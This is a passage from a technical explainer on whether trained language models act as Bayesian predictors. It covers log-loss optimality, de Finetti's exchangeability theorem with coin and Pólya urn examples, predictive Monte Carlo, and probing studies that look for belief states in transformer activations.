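Here N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, m the number of features the network can learn, d the dimension of an example, and α a measure of smoothness. A network with more features can come closer to the Bayesian forecast but needs more data. The gap between the network's forecast and the Bayesian one goes to zero if the network grows and the amount of data grows faster than the network.

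The network must also be large enough to represent the Bayesian forecast, and the size it needs depends on the source. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 coin flips, but the forecast depends only on the number of heads, which has 101 possible values. Ortega and colleagues note that for a source whose sequences can't be summarized this way, the number of different cases a network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

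Even with a large enough network and enough data, training has to find the right weights. Wakayama and Suzuki prove their bound for weights that minimise the training loss, and Ortega and colleagues call their corresponding assumption "a very strong assumption". Genewein and colleagues accept that limited data, limited networks and imperfect optimisation may keep language models away from the Bayesian ideal, but argue that models will get closer to it as they improve. That follows mathematically for average loss on text like the training text, but not for every prompt. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, prove that for any KL divergence above zero, however small, some distribution lies within that divergence of Xie and colleagues' mixture and still gets the answer wrong on sufficiently long prompts. Such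 prompts are so rare among documents that mistakes on them barely raise the expected loss. If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, a mistake that adds 10 to the loss on it raises the expected loss by 0.00000001. The proof shows only that such bad in-context learners exist, and gradient descent may not tend to find them.

For inputs that never occur in training, the expected loss doesn't depend on the forecast. Bayes' rule gives no forecast for them either, because it would have to divide zero by zero. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which break the rule that all the a's come first. The model still completed 43.7% of them so that the numbers of a's and b's matched. Models they trained with additional helpful or harmful examples reached the same test loss but matched the numbers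 far more or less often. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, which are tendencies that come from the network's design and the way it learns.

Even when Bayes' rule gives a forecast for unfamiliar data, the forecast may be bad. Suppose the forecaster who expects either the 0.8 coin or the 0.2 coin is given a fair coin. Over many flips, either heads or tails usually builds up a large lead, so the forecaster will usually be almost certain of one of the two coins and have an average log loss of about 0.916 per flip. Ignoring the earlier flips would give a loss of 0.693. Genewein and colleagues conclude that when a task is substantially unlike anything in the training mixture, a better prompt may not be enough, and changing the weights may be necessary.

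### Is the result a tautology?

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves the central result in a couple of lines. The forecast that minimises expected log loss is the true conditional probability, and Bayes' rule lets us write that probability as an average over the posterior. A sceptic could accept the first step but object that the second seems to add nothing, since the best predictor of anything is its true conditional distribution, whether or not we call it Bayesian.

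The lookup table over whole documents also has a latent variable, so answering that the latent variable is real would not be enough.

The sceptic is right about the result in its most general form. But the result becomes testable when someone specifies the sources and the prior without looking at the model's behaviour. Together they determine the correct forecast for every possible past, including pasts that appeared in no training sequence, so a trained model can be checked against it. Feder and Urbanke use the Bayesian forecast in this way. In one of their families of sources, a Bayesian can partly predict what follows a token on its first appearance from what followed other tokens. In another family, what followed other tokens is uninformative, so the Bayesian can only guess uniformly. A network trained on either family could fail to match the Bayesian forecast.

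The result also means that the best predictor changes its forecasts as it processes more flips, even though its weights are fixed. Ortega and colleagues stress that the mixture is an adaptive strategy and not a static average. With the two coins, a model that always forecasts 50% heads, the average of its sources, has an average loss of 0.693. No model can get below that unless its forecasts change with the flips it has already processed.

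Counting flips, updating a posterior and memorising forecasts can all lead to the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine how the network computes those forecasts. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any architecture and that their claim is about the function from inputs to outputs. Ortega and colleagues add that log loss doesn't force a network to keep the smallest possible memory, and that training runs with different random starting weights can produce different sets of memory states. Matching predictions may not even identify the posterior. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) give an example in which two priors lead to posteriors with very different shapes but the same mean, and therefore the same point predictions.

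Proving something about a model's activations from its good predictions requires further assumptions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the vector from which a model computes its forecast is approximately a linear function of the log posterior probabilities of the latent concepts. One of its assumptions is that the context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about which concepts produced them. Short sequences from the two coins don't satisfy this, because after two heads and two tails the coins are equally likely again.

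## Exchangeable sequences and de Finetti's theorem

The argument from log loss starts with hidden sources and works out the best forecast. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that starts instead with observations whose order carries no information, and derives a hidden source and a prior over it. If a model assigns the same probability to every ordering of the same observations, its forecasts are those of a Bayesian with some prior, even if nobody gave the model one.

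### Exchangeable does not mean independent

A random sequence is exchangeable if its probability stays the same when its items are reordered. If three coin flips are exchangeable, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all have the same probability. Sequences with a different number of heads can have a different probability. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if reordering any finite number of its items leaves the probabilities unchanged.

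Independent flips of a single coin are exchangeable, but flips can also be exchangeable without being independent. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012), a page of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives an example like the earlier bag of two coins, except that these coins land heads 75% and 25% of the time. After n flips with h heads, the odds in favour of the 75% coin are 3^(2h − n) to 1. The flips are exchangeable because these odds depend only on the number of heads, not their order, but they aren't independent because each flip changes the odds.

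A forecaster who treated the flips as independent would never learn anything from them. Fortini and Petrone (2025) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that dependence between the flips need not be physical. Each flip is evidence about the coin, even though it doesn't affect the next flip.

### The theorem and why it holds

Take any infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. According to de Finetti's theorem, there is a probability distribution π over the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that every sequence of n items with h ones has the probability

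P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n − h) dπ(θ).

A coin that lands on "one" with probability θ produces the sequence with probability θ^h (1 − θ)^(n − h). The integral averages this probability over coins, just as the sum averaged over the two coins in the bag. Here θ is the latent variable and π is the prior, and only one π gives the correct probabilities for all sequences. If the items can take more than two values, θ is a whole distribution over those values instead of a single number.

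To see why this is true, suppose we know only that the first N items contain K ones. All arrangements of those ones are equally likely, so the first few items behave like balls drawn without replacement from an urn with K balls marked "one" and N − K marked "zero". If N is large, removing a few balls hardly changes the proportions in the urn, so the draws are almost like flips of a coin with bias K/N. For example, if half the balls are marked "one", the probability of drawing two in a row is 0.222 with 10 balls, 0.2475 with 100 and 0.24975 with 1,000, compared with 0.25 for two flips of a fair coin. As N grows, K/N approaches a limit θ, which can differ from one run of the process to another, and π is the distribution of θ across runs.

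### The Pólya urn

An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The probability of red-red-black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of red-black-red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Any sequence with r reds and b blacks has probability r! b! / (r + b + 1)!, whatever the order, because changing the order only rearranges the numerators.

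There is no coin here, and the contents of the urn change with every draw. But the sequence is exchangeable, so some mixture of coins must have exactly the same probabilities. It turns out to be the uniform mixture, in which every bias is equally common:

∫ θ² (1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

After *r* reds in *n* draws, the chance of another red is (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This is the add-one rule again, but without averaging over coins. Over a long run, the proportion of red balls settles to a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An urn that starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones corresponds to a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

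### Why the sequence has to be infinite

Suppose someone draws both balls from the original urn without putting either back. The result is red-black or black-red, each with probability 1/2, so the sequence is exchangeable. But no mixture of coins could produce it, because two flips of any coin match with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², which is at least 1/2, while these two balls never match.

When someone draws without replacement, a red makes another red less likely, which can't happen in a mixture of coins. This negative correlation must get weaker as the sequence gets longer, since the correlation between two items in an exchangeable sequence of length N can't be lower than −1/(N − 1). The limit is −1 for two items and about −0.01 for 100, and items in an infinite exchangeable sequence can't be negatively correlated. Language models process a limited number of tokens, so the theorem applies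 to them only approximately, although Shalizi notes that finite exchangeable sequences must in a sense be close to mixtures.

### A prior without a parameter

The latent variable θ in de Finetti's theorem is the long-run proportion of ones, so anyone who could see the whole infinite sequence would know it exactly. Uncertainty about θ is therefore uncertainty about observations that haven't arrived yet.

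This is the basis of the predictive view of Bayesian statistics, which Fortini and Petrone review. Statisticians usually choose a prior and a model of the data, then derive forecasts. In the predictive approach, they directly specify a forecast for the first item, a forecast for the second given the first, and so on. If the resulting sequence is exchangeable, these forecasts determine a prior. Fortini and Petrone also state that the forecasts and the observed proportions then converge to the same limit with probability one.

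De Finetti treated exchangeability as a forecaster's judgment that the order of the data is uninformative, not as a physical property of the data. When balls are drawn with replacement from an urn whose contents are fixed but unknown, a forecaster who makes this judgment will forecast as if the contents had been chosen at random from a prior, although nobody chose them that way. A predictor can therefore have a prior in de Finetti's sense even if its workings contain no parameter for the prior to describe and nothing was ever drawn from that prior. If a language model's forecasts for coin flips imply a certain prior over coins, that prior describes the forecasts and doesn't tell us how common coins of each bias were in its training text.

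### Sequences where order matters

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but aren't equally likely. In 1980, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman extended the theorem to sequences where it matters which item follows which. A sequence is Markov exchangeable if any two possible outcomes with the same first item and the same number of transitions of each kind are equally likely. For example, 00101 and 01001 both start with 0 and have one transition from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, so they must be equally likely. 00011 has the same digits but different transitions, so its probability may differ.

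A Markov exchangeable sequence that keeps returning to its first item is a mixture of Markov chains, which are processes whose next item depends only on the current one. The sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a table of transition probabilities at random and then used it throughout. The table, like the bias of a coin, can be recovered from long-run proportions. The condition about returning rules out, for example, a sequence that is always three zeros followed by ones forever. That sequence is trivially Markov exchangeable, but a Markov chain can't produce it every time, because the chain's next item can't depend on how many zeros have already appeared.

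Aswadi and colleagues describe the general version, where the next item depends on the last k items. A larger k comes closer to real text but makes the table enormous. With 50,000 tokens and k = 2, the table has 2.5 billion rows, one for each pair of tokens. A single document would provide evidence about only a tiny fraction of the rows, so nearly all the useful knowledge would have to be in the prior.

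An even more general theorem applies to stationary processes, in which a pattern is equally likely to occur at any position. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, whose long-run frequencies are the same on every run, and Shalizi describes de Finetti's theorem as a special case. But we learn much less about the source from the general theorem, because an ergodic source can be a coin or an extremely complicated machine. The mixture's latent variable also stays the same for the whole sequence, so it could be the language a play is in, but not which character is speaking.

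### Training as fitting a prior, sampling as inference

Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, apply the predictive view to models trained on next-token prediction. They assume exchangeability only between larger units, such as documents or question-answer pairs, and not between individual tokens. In their main example, a model forecasts a patient's answers to mental health questions. The patient's condition is the latent variable, and the answers are the data.

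They compare pretraining to empirical Bayes, a method in which a statistician chooses the prior that makes the observed data most probable. Minimising log loss also makes the observed sequences as probable as possible, but it adjusts the forecasts and leaves the prior implicit. In a workshop paper on the same idea, *Pre-training and In-context Learning IS Bayesian Inference a la De Finetti*, Ye, Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that pretraining "is precisely empirical Bayes".

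To get a posterior, Ye and Namkoong have the model generate a long series of imaginary future observations, then calculate the parameter from that series. If the model is exchangeable, each run gives one random draw from the posterior. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two coins to explain why the runs need to be long. Coin A is fair. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The forecast for the next flip is 50% heads for both coins, but long continuations for coin A are about half heads, while each continuation for coin B is all heads or all tails. From these continuations, one can tell that a single flip of coin B would remove all uncertainty about later flips, while no number of flips would do so for coin A.

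In experiments with synthetic data, a program made better decisions when it used long continuations instead of one-step forecasts. When it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown average rewards, it missed out on up to 60% less reward. It also needed just over a tenth as many labels to reach the same accuracy when it chose which data points to have labelled.

Ye and Namkoong tested the recovered posteriors on linear regression, where the latent variable is a set of coefficients and the correct posterior is known. With one coefficient, the KL divergence between the recovered and correct posteriors was 0.083 when the training sequences had 8 data points and 0.023 when they had 128. With eight coefficients, it was 6.187 and 0.187 respectively. Ye and Namkoong describe their central observation as "tautological", which is true for a perfectly exchangeable model, but how closely a trained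 network approximates such a model has to be tested. In these experiments, it depended heavily on the length of the training sequences.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues used this kind of sampling to find out what prior and posterior a network's forecasts imply. The method is called predictive Monte Carlo, and Fortini and Petrone had introduced it for statistical models in general. It needs no access to the activations:

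1. Give the network a prompt and sample a long continuation.
2. Calculate the latent variable from the prompt and the continuation together. For coin flips, this is the proportion of ones.
3. Repeat many times. The results approximate the network's implicit posterior, or its implicit prior if the prompt was empty.

A two-layer transformer was trained on flips of coins whose biases were drawn from the uniform prior, then given a prompt of 32 flips with 5 ones. The correct posterior for the coin's bias is Beta(6, 28), which has a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. The proportions of ones in 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each closely followed this distribution, and the model's implicit prior was close to uniform.

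The Pólya urn shows why this works. If an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball and produces 5 reds and 27 blacks, it then contains 6 red balls and 28 black ones. Each continuation is another run from that point, and the proportion of reds in an endless run follows Beta(6, 28). Stopping after 450 draws would reduce the standard deviation for a perfect predictor only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.062.

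A single forecast would reveal much less. After the same prompt, a perfect Bayesian and a forecaster who is certain that the coin's bias is 17.6% would both give the next flip a 17.6% chance of being a one. Their forecasts would differ only after more flips. If the next ten were all ones, the Bayesian's forecast would rise to 36%, while the other forecaster's would stay at 17.6%.

Comparing only average predictions can hide differences between priors. In an example from Aswadi and colleagues, two priors lead to the same average predictions, but for a certain new input, one gives a forecast with a single peak and the other gives a forecast with two. Forecasts after every possible continuation would identify the prior, because only one prior fits a given exchangeable sequence. Nobody can check all of these forecasts, but generating long continuations gives a sample of them.

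They applied the method to three kinds of data: draws from urns with 12 colours, linear regression with eight coefficients, and Markov chains with ten states. In each case they trained networks on a limited number of sources, such as eight particular urns. With few sources, the implicit prior matched the list of training sources, and the posterior matched the correct one on prompts from those sources, though less clearly for Markov chains. With more sources, the posterior moved towards that of a Bayesian who knows only the general family the sources came from. With 32 urns, a network's posterior first approached this general-family posterior and later moved back towards the one based on the list. The shift with the number of urns appeared in the posteriors but not in the usual comparison of next-token forecasts at the same prompt length.

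On regression prompts from unfamiliar sources, the implicit posterior matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network departed from both or the method, predictive Monte Carlo, failed. The method works only if the network's continuations eventually behave like an exchangeable sequence. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026), trained networks typically produce sequences that are only approximately exchangeable. The martingale property is sufficient for the method to work, but Aswadi and colleagues didn't verify it or any weaker condition for their networks. A match with a known posterior is convincing without such a check, but a large language model usually has no known posterior to compare with, and they say it is unknown whether the method would carry over.

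### Does the theorem apply to language models?

Text isn't exchangeable, so Ye and Namkoong treat larger units as the items. The lines about Einstein and Gandhi in a prompt about nationalities, for example, could swap places without changing the task. Even words can be treated as exchangeable for some purposes. Topic models ignore word order and infer what a document is about from the words it contains. But treating whole examples as items doesn't explain how a model predicts the words within an example. The items also need something in common. If neighbouring documents in the training data were unrelated, their order wouldn't matter, but a model couldn't learn anything about one from another. So the argument works best for text that contains many items of the same kind, such as lists, tables and collections of exam questions.

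Another objection is that a standard transformer uses position information, so swapping two examples can change its prediction. Ye and Namkoong designed a transformer that has no position information and treats each data point as one token. It had 0.2 million weights, but on sequences longer than those in training, it predicted much better than a version of GPT-2 with 9 million weights.

Mittal and colleagues, from the same research group, later showed that making a model ignore the order of past items does not guarantee exchangeability. In their counterexample, the first two items are independent, and each is a one with probability 2/3. The third is a zero with probability equal to the average of the first two. Swapping the first two items never changes the forecast for the third, but the sequence 110 has probability 4/9 and its reordering 101 has probability 1/9. The missing condition,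 given by Fortini and Petrone, is that swapping the next two items must not change their joint forecast. Mittal and colleagues also found that a model with ordinary one-way attention, where each data point attends only to earlier ones, did about as well as an order-invariant model on sequences of the training length and about 10% better on longer ones. Building in invariance to the order of past items therefore seems to have no clear advantage over letting the network learn from exchangeable data.

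Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects prevent a model from matching a Bayesian exactly, but argue that what matters is how much they increase log loss. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 70%, and a model gives 60% for one order of the examples and 80% for the other. Averaging the two would give the Bayesian forecast, while using only one of them adds 0.036 bits of log loss on average. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on sequences of 256 coin flips, after mixing 1% of a uniform forecast into the models' own. The total gap from the Bayesian forecast, including errors unrelated to order, was 0.020 bits per flip for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-weight model.

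These gaps are small compared with the 1 bit of loss from predicting a fair flip. But after 256 flips, not knowing the coin's exact bias adds only about 0.003 bits to a Bayesian's loss. The smaller model's gap is about seven times that, so its forecasts are good but not precise enough to show that it weighs the remaining uncertainty as a Bayesian would.

Even perfect exchangeability would not show how a network makes its forecasts. De Finetti's theorem proves that some prior would lead to the same forecasts, not that the network stores that prior or averages over it. The Pólya urn produces exchangeable draws without doing either. Ye and Namkoong call sampling forward "explicit" Bayesian inference, and the whole procedure does produce a posterior. But in the coin example, that posterior comes from 1,000 continuations and a calculation outside the network. To forecast only the next flip, a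 rule based on counts is enough, and the prior can remain implicit in that rule.

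## Hidden structure that models encode in their activations

A rule can forecast coin flips from the counts of heads and tails alone, because those counts contain everything about past flips that helps predict later ones. For other kinds of data, researchers can also work out what information about the past a good predictor must keep and then look for it in a trained network's activations.

### Sufficient statistics and belief states

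In the earlier example of a bag with an 80% coin and a 20% coin, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. Someone who remembers only that heads are ahead by one can forecast all later flips as well as someone with the full list. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it keeps everything about the past flips that helps predict later ones. The full list is also a sufficient statistic, but it includes details that don't improve the forecast.

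A belief state is the probability distribution over a process's hidden states, given the observations so far. Here the hidden state is the coin, so the belief state is the posterior. Each lead corresponds to exactly one probability for the first coin, and no two leads share a probability. A lead of one head, for example, corresponds to 80%. The belief state and the lead therefore contain the same information, and the belief state is a sufficient statistic with no superfluous information.

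The forecast for a coin's next flip can contain less information than the posterior over the coin's bias. If every bias is equally common, the chance of heads is 50% both before any flips and after five heads and five tails. One more head would raise it to 67% in the first case but only to 54% in the second. A network that also tracks the number of flips can recover the missing information, since a forecast of 50% after ten flips can only mean five heads. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, argue more generally that when data are exchangeable, the vector from which a perfect predictor computes its forecasts is a sufficient statistic.

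To look for a belief state in a network, researchers usually train a linear probe. They run the network on many sequences, record its activations, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct belief state for each sequence. They then fit weights so that weighted sums of the activations come as close as possible to the correct values, and test the fit on other sequences. A common score is R², the share of the variation in the correct values that the probe reproduces, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

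### Topics, where word order matters little

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) treat text as nearly exchangeable when studying topics, because topics depend little on word order. By de Finetti's theorem, predicting the words would then implicitly involve inferring the document's topics, so they expected to find those topics in the model's activations.

The study used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model. LDA treats a topic as a probability distribution over words and gives each document its own mixture of topics, such as 70% weather and 30% politics. It generates each word by drawing a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. The mixture is the latent variable.

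Zhang and colleagues made up five topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each. They trained a small transformer to predict the next word, froze its weights, and trained a linear probe to recover each document's topic mixture. The probe identified the document's largest topic 82.8% of the time. Even LDA, fitted to the same kind of data, was right only 87% of the time, because 100 words are not always enough to determine which topic is largest.

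A much simpler system did slightly better than this seemingly near-ideal result, reaching 85.8%. It gave each word its own vector and trained these vectors together with the probe. Each word is separate evidence about the topics, so a probe can do much of the inference itself if it receives information from every word. For some data sets, Zhang and colleagues gave the probe the average of the transformer's vectors at all positions, which also combines evidence outside the transformer.

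As a control, they generated five data sets, each from a different set of topics, trained a transformer on each, and probed every transformer on all five. If the transformers had only given each word an arbitrary vector, the probes should have worked about equally well on every data set. The probes worked well only on the data set that the transformer had been trained on, so training must have organised the words by topic. The control doesn't show that the transformer itself combined the evidence from different words.

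For ordinary text nobody knows the true mixtures, so Zhang and colleagues fitted LDA with 20 topics to two collections and used its estimates as the target. One collection was 20 Newsgroups, about 18,000 informal online posts, and the other was WikiText-103, which consists of good Wikipedia articles. The probe's accuracy on the largest topic was as follows:

| Model | 20 Newsgroups | WikiText-103 |
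|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 62.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 62.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama 2-Chat (7 billion) | 62.9% | 85.3% |
| BERT (110 million) | 56.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3% | 58.1% |

Guessing would score 5%. (BERT is trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides.) The trained models clearly beat the random one, but the random one still scored 58.1% on Wikipedia, so a probe can do well even on a network that has learned nothing. Llama 2 is more than 50 times the size of the smallest GPT-2 and scores about the same, so topics seem to be an easy latent variable, or LDA's estimates are too rough to reveal any difference. Post-training made little difference either. More tellingly, the probe did better at positions where the model predicted words better, even after correcting for position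 and the document's overall predictability.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths extended the argument from topics to several artificial processes with known answers. They trained three-layer transformers on sequences of numbers drawn from normal distributions with unknown mean and spread. A network only had to predict the average of the numbers so far to minimise its loss, but the probe could recover the spread as well as the mean. The probe also worked on new sequences centred on 5 instead of 1.

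They then checked whether the network had simply stored the numbers. A probe on the activations at the tenth number could recover the mean and spread of all ten. It could also recover the tenth number almost perfectly, but the other nine only very roughly. The activations therefore mostly summarized the numbers rather than storing each one.

In another experiment, each sequence consisted of points from one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, the probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time when the grid lines were evenly spaced and 88.5% when they were not. The network's vectors had only 128 entries, but that is enough in principle because the posterior depends only on the number of points and the smallest and largest coordinates. These probes end with a softmax, so they test whether the logarithm of the posterior is a linear function of the activations, which is the form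 Liu and colleagues derive in their theorem.

The expanded journal version by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) combines these experiments with the work on topics. It presents topics as one interpretable part of a sufficient statistic that nobody can write down in full for real language.

### Hidden states that change

A document's mixture of topics stays the same throughout, but other latent variables, such as which character in a play is speaking, change as the text goes on. Statisticians call inference about a changing state Bayesian filtering. At each token, the observer weighs every hidden state by the probability that it would produce that token, then works out which state the process is likely to have moved to.

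Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The hidden state is which of the three is due next. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. The probability of seeing a 1 is 0 if the 0 was due, 1 if the 1 was due and 1/2 if the random bit was due. Multiplying each by 1/3 gives 0, 1/3 and 1/6, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The process has also moved on one step, so the random bit is now due with probability 2/3 and the 0 with probability 1/3. If a second 1 follows, it must be the random bit, and the observer knows the state from then on.

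| Tokens so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random bit is due | Forecast for a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows have the same length and the same next-token forecast but different belief states. If the next token is a 0 in both cases, the sequences become 1, 0, 0, which must continue with a 1, and 0, 1, 0, which must continue with a 0. So for processes like this one, the forecast is not a sufficient statistic, even when combined with the position. A probe can therefore test whether a network encodes more than its next forecast.

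Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Every state can produce every token, so an observer is never certain of the state. The three probabilities in a belief state add up to 1, so we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Each token moves the point according to its own rule. Applying these three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

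They trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct belief states. The map's output closely resembled the fractal. The resemblance appeared gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to the inputs, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have produced the fractal from arbitrary data.

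In Mess3, belief states that are far apart also lead to different forecasts, so the network might have been encoding only its forecasts. Shai and colleagues also tested a process in which many of the 36 distinct belief states share a next-token forecast. This process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The distances between the network's encodings of these states matched the distances between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for the distances between next-token forecasts. However, no single layer contained the whole belief state, so the probe needed the activations of all layers together, which also gave it more inputs to fit with.

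How does a transformer get a belief state without processing the tokens one at a time? Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied this in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Attention adds up a contribution from each earlier token, and the weight of a token falls by a constant factor with distance. In one of their examples the factor was 0.55 per step. The sum closely followed the formula

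initial belief + Σ (belief given token *s* alone − initial belief),

where the sum runs over all tokens so far. Bayes' rule multiplies evidence, so adding it up can't be exactly right. If each of three tokens alone would raise a state's probability from 33% to 60%, the formula gives 113%. After the attention step, the activations did form a fractal, but the wrong one. The feed-forward part of the layer then turned it into something close to the correct fractal. At least in this network, the belief state is real, but the network recalculates it at every position by a shortcut and a correction.

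Text also comes from many sources, which adds uncertainty. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from two versions of Mess3 with different probabilities. Each sequence came entirely from one version, and both versions used the same three tokens, so no single token revealed the source. An ideal observer has to infer both which source is active and which state that source is in. If source A has a probability of 70%, and its first state has a probability of 50% given source A, the belief state's entry for that combination is 35%. The belief state has six such entries, three for each source. As evidence for one source builds up, the entries for the other shrink towards zero.

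A linear map recovered these six probabilities from the residual stream with an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. Because the six probabilities add up to 1, the belief state has five dimensions, while a forecast over three tokens has only two. So the network encoded much more than it needed to predict the next token.

### Why one-token training can encode the whole future

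Shai and colleagues explain this by the losses on later tokens. Two pasts, such as 1, 0 and 0, 1, may lead to the same forecast now but different forecasts later. A predictor that discards the difference between them will have a higher loss on a later token. Training adds up the losses at all positions, so the best predictor must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different forecasts at any point.

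A recurrent network's memory is its only connection to the past, so that memory has to contain a sufficient statistic. A transformer, however, can use attention to go back to earlier tokens. It could treat 1, 0 and 0, 1 identically at the second position and compute the difference at the third. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and present it as a hypothesis.

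*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some processes, a model can predict the next token perfectly even though the vector from which it computes its forecast is not a belief state. The paper also proves this for models that predict several tokens at once, since two pasts can give the same forecast for those tokens and still differ in what comes after them.

The transformer's design explains how both results can be true. Later positions use attention to read information from earlier positions, so losses on later tokens also shape the activations at those earlier positions. But attention never reads the last layer's output, which is used only to predict the next token at its own position. Training therefore rewards encoding information about the distant future in the earlier layers but not in the last one. This is consistent with the result for the process with 36 belief states,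 where the probe failed on the final layer.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) make the stronger criticism that next-token training doesn't push a transformer to compress the past into a summary at all. They propose an additional training objective, NextLat, in which a small network predicts the final vector at the next position from the final vector at the current position and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token forecasts are both perfect, the final vector must be a belief state, in the broad sense of a sufficient statistic for the entire future.

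One experiment compared ordinary next-token training with NextLat on 91 million random routes through Manhattan. A route's future depends only on the current intersection and the destination, so a perfect predictor would give the same continuations for any two routes that share both. The transformer with ordinary training always gave a legal turn as its top prediction on routes like those in training. But it continued equivalent routes identically only 65% of the time, compared with 71% for NextLat. Its final vectors effectively used 160 dimensions, while NextLat's used 53. When a program forced random detours on the models, 85% of the ordinary transformer's routes were valid, compared with 95% of NextLat's.

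The 65% figure shows that the ordinary transformer's forecasts still depended on irrelevant details of the route, so it was not a perfect predictor even though its top predictions were all legal. The 160 dimensions are weaker evidence against a belief state, because a network can encode a belief state alongside other information. Teoh and colleagues also measured the final layer, where the theory gives the least reason to expect a belief state. In a language model with 1.3 billion weights, NextLat raised average accuracy on a set of benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse, so compact summaries may matter less for ordinary text than for maps.

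Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give correct next-token probabilities without the geometry they found. A network could encode the same information differently, for example with one set of numbers for the source and separate ones for the state within each source. They also report that the predicted geometry appears most cleanly when the initial weights are small. The belief states in these networks are therefore evidence about what gradient descent tends to find, and log loss alone does not guarantee them.

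### Models trained on natural text

Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for a large language model reading an ordinary paragraph. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) therefore used a task where it can be calculated. They gave a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, a long list of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecast closely matched the curve. Probes identified which of nine possible means the numbers had, with accuracy rising from 87% at the earliest layer to 99% at the last.

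The activations for different means lay along a curve, and a probe that distinguished a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only for nearby means. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's forecast quickly moved to the new mean, but it also became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Llama was never trained on this task, so the result extends the work on small networks. It provides less evidence about uncertainty, because after 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the average estimates the true mean to within about 10, which makes an estimate of the mean almost the same as a full posterior over it. Sarfati and colleagues also caution that their results are limited to numbers.

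Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, without specifying the latent variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped related features and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as probabilities over a few hidden states would. Levinson found 13 candidate groups, including one whose corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text.

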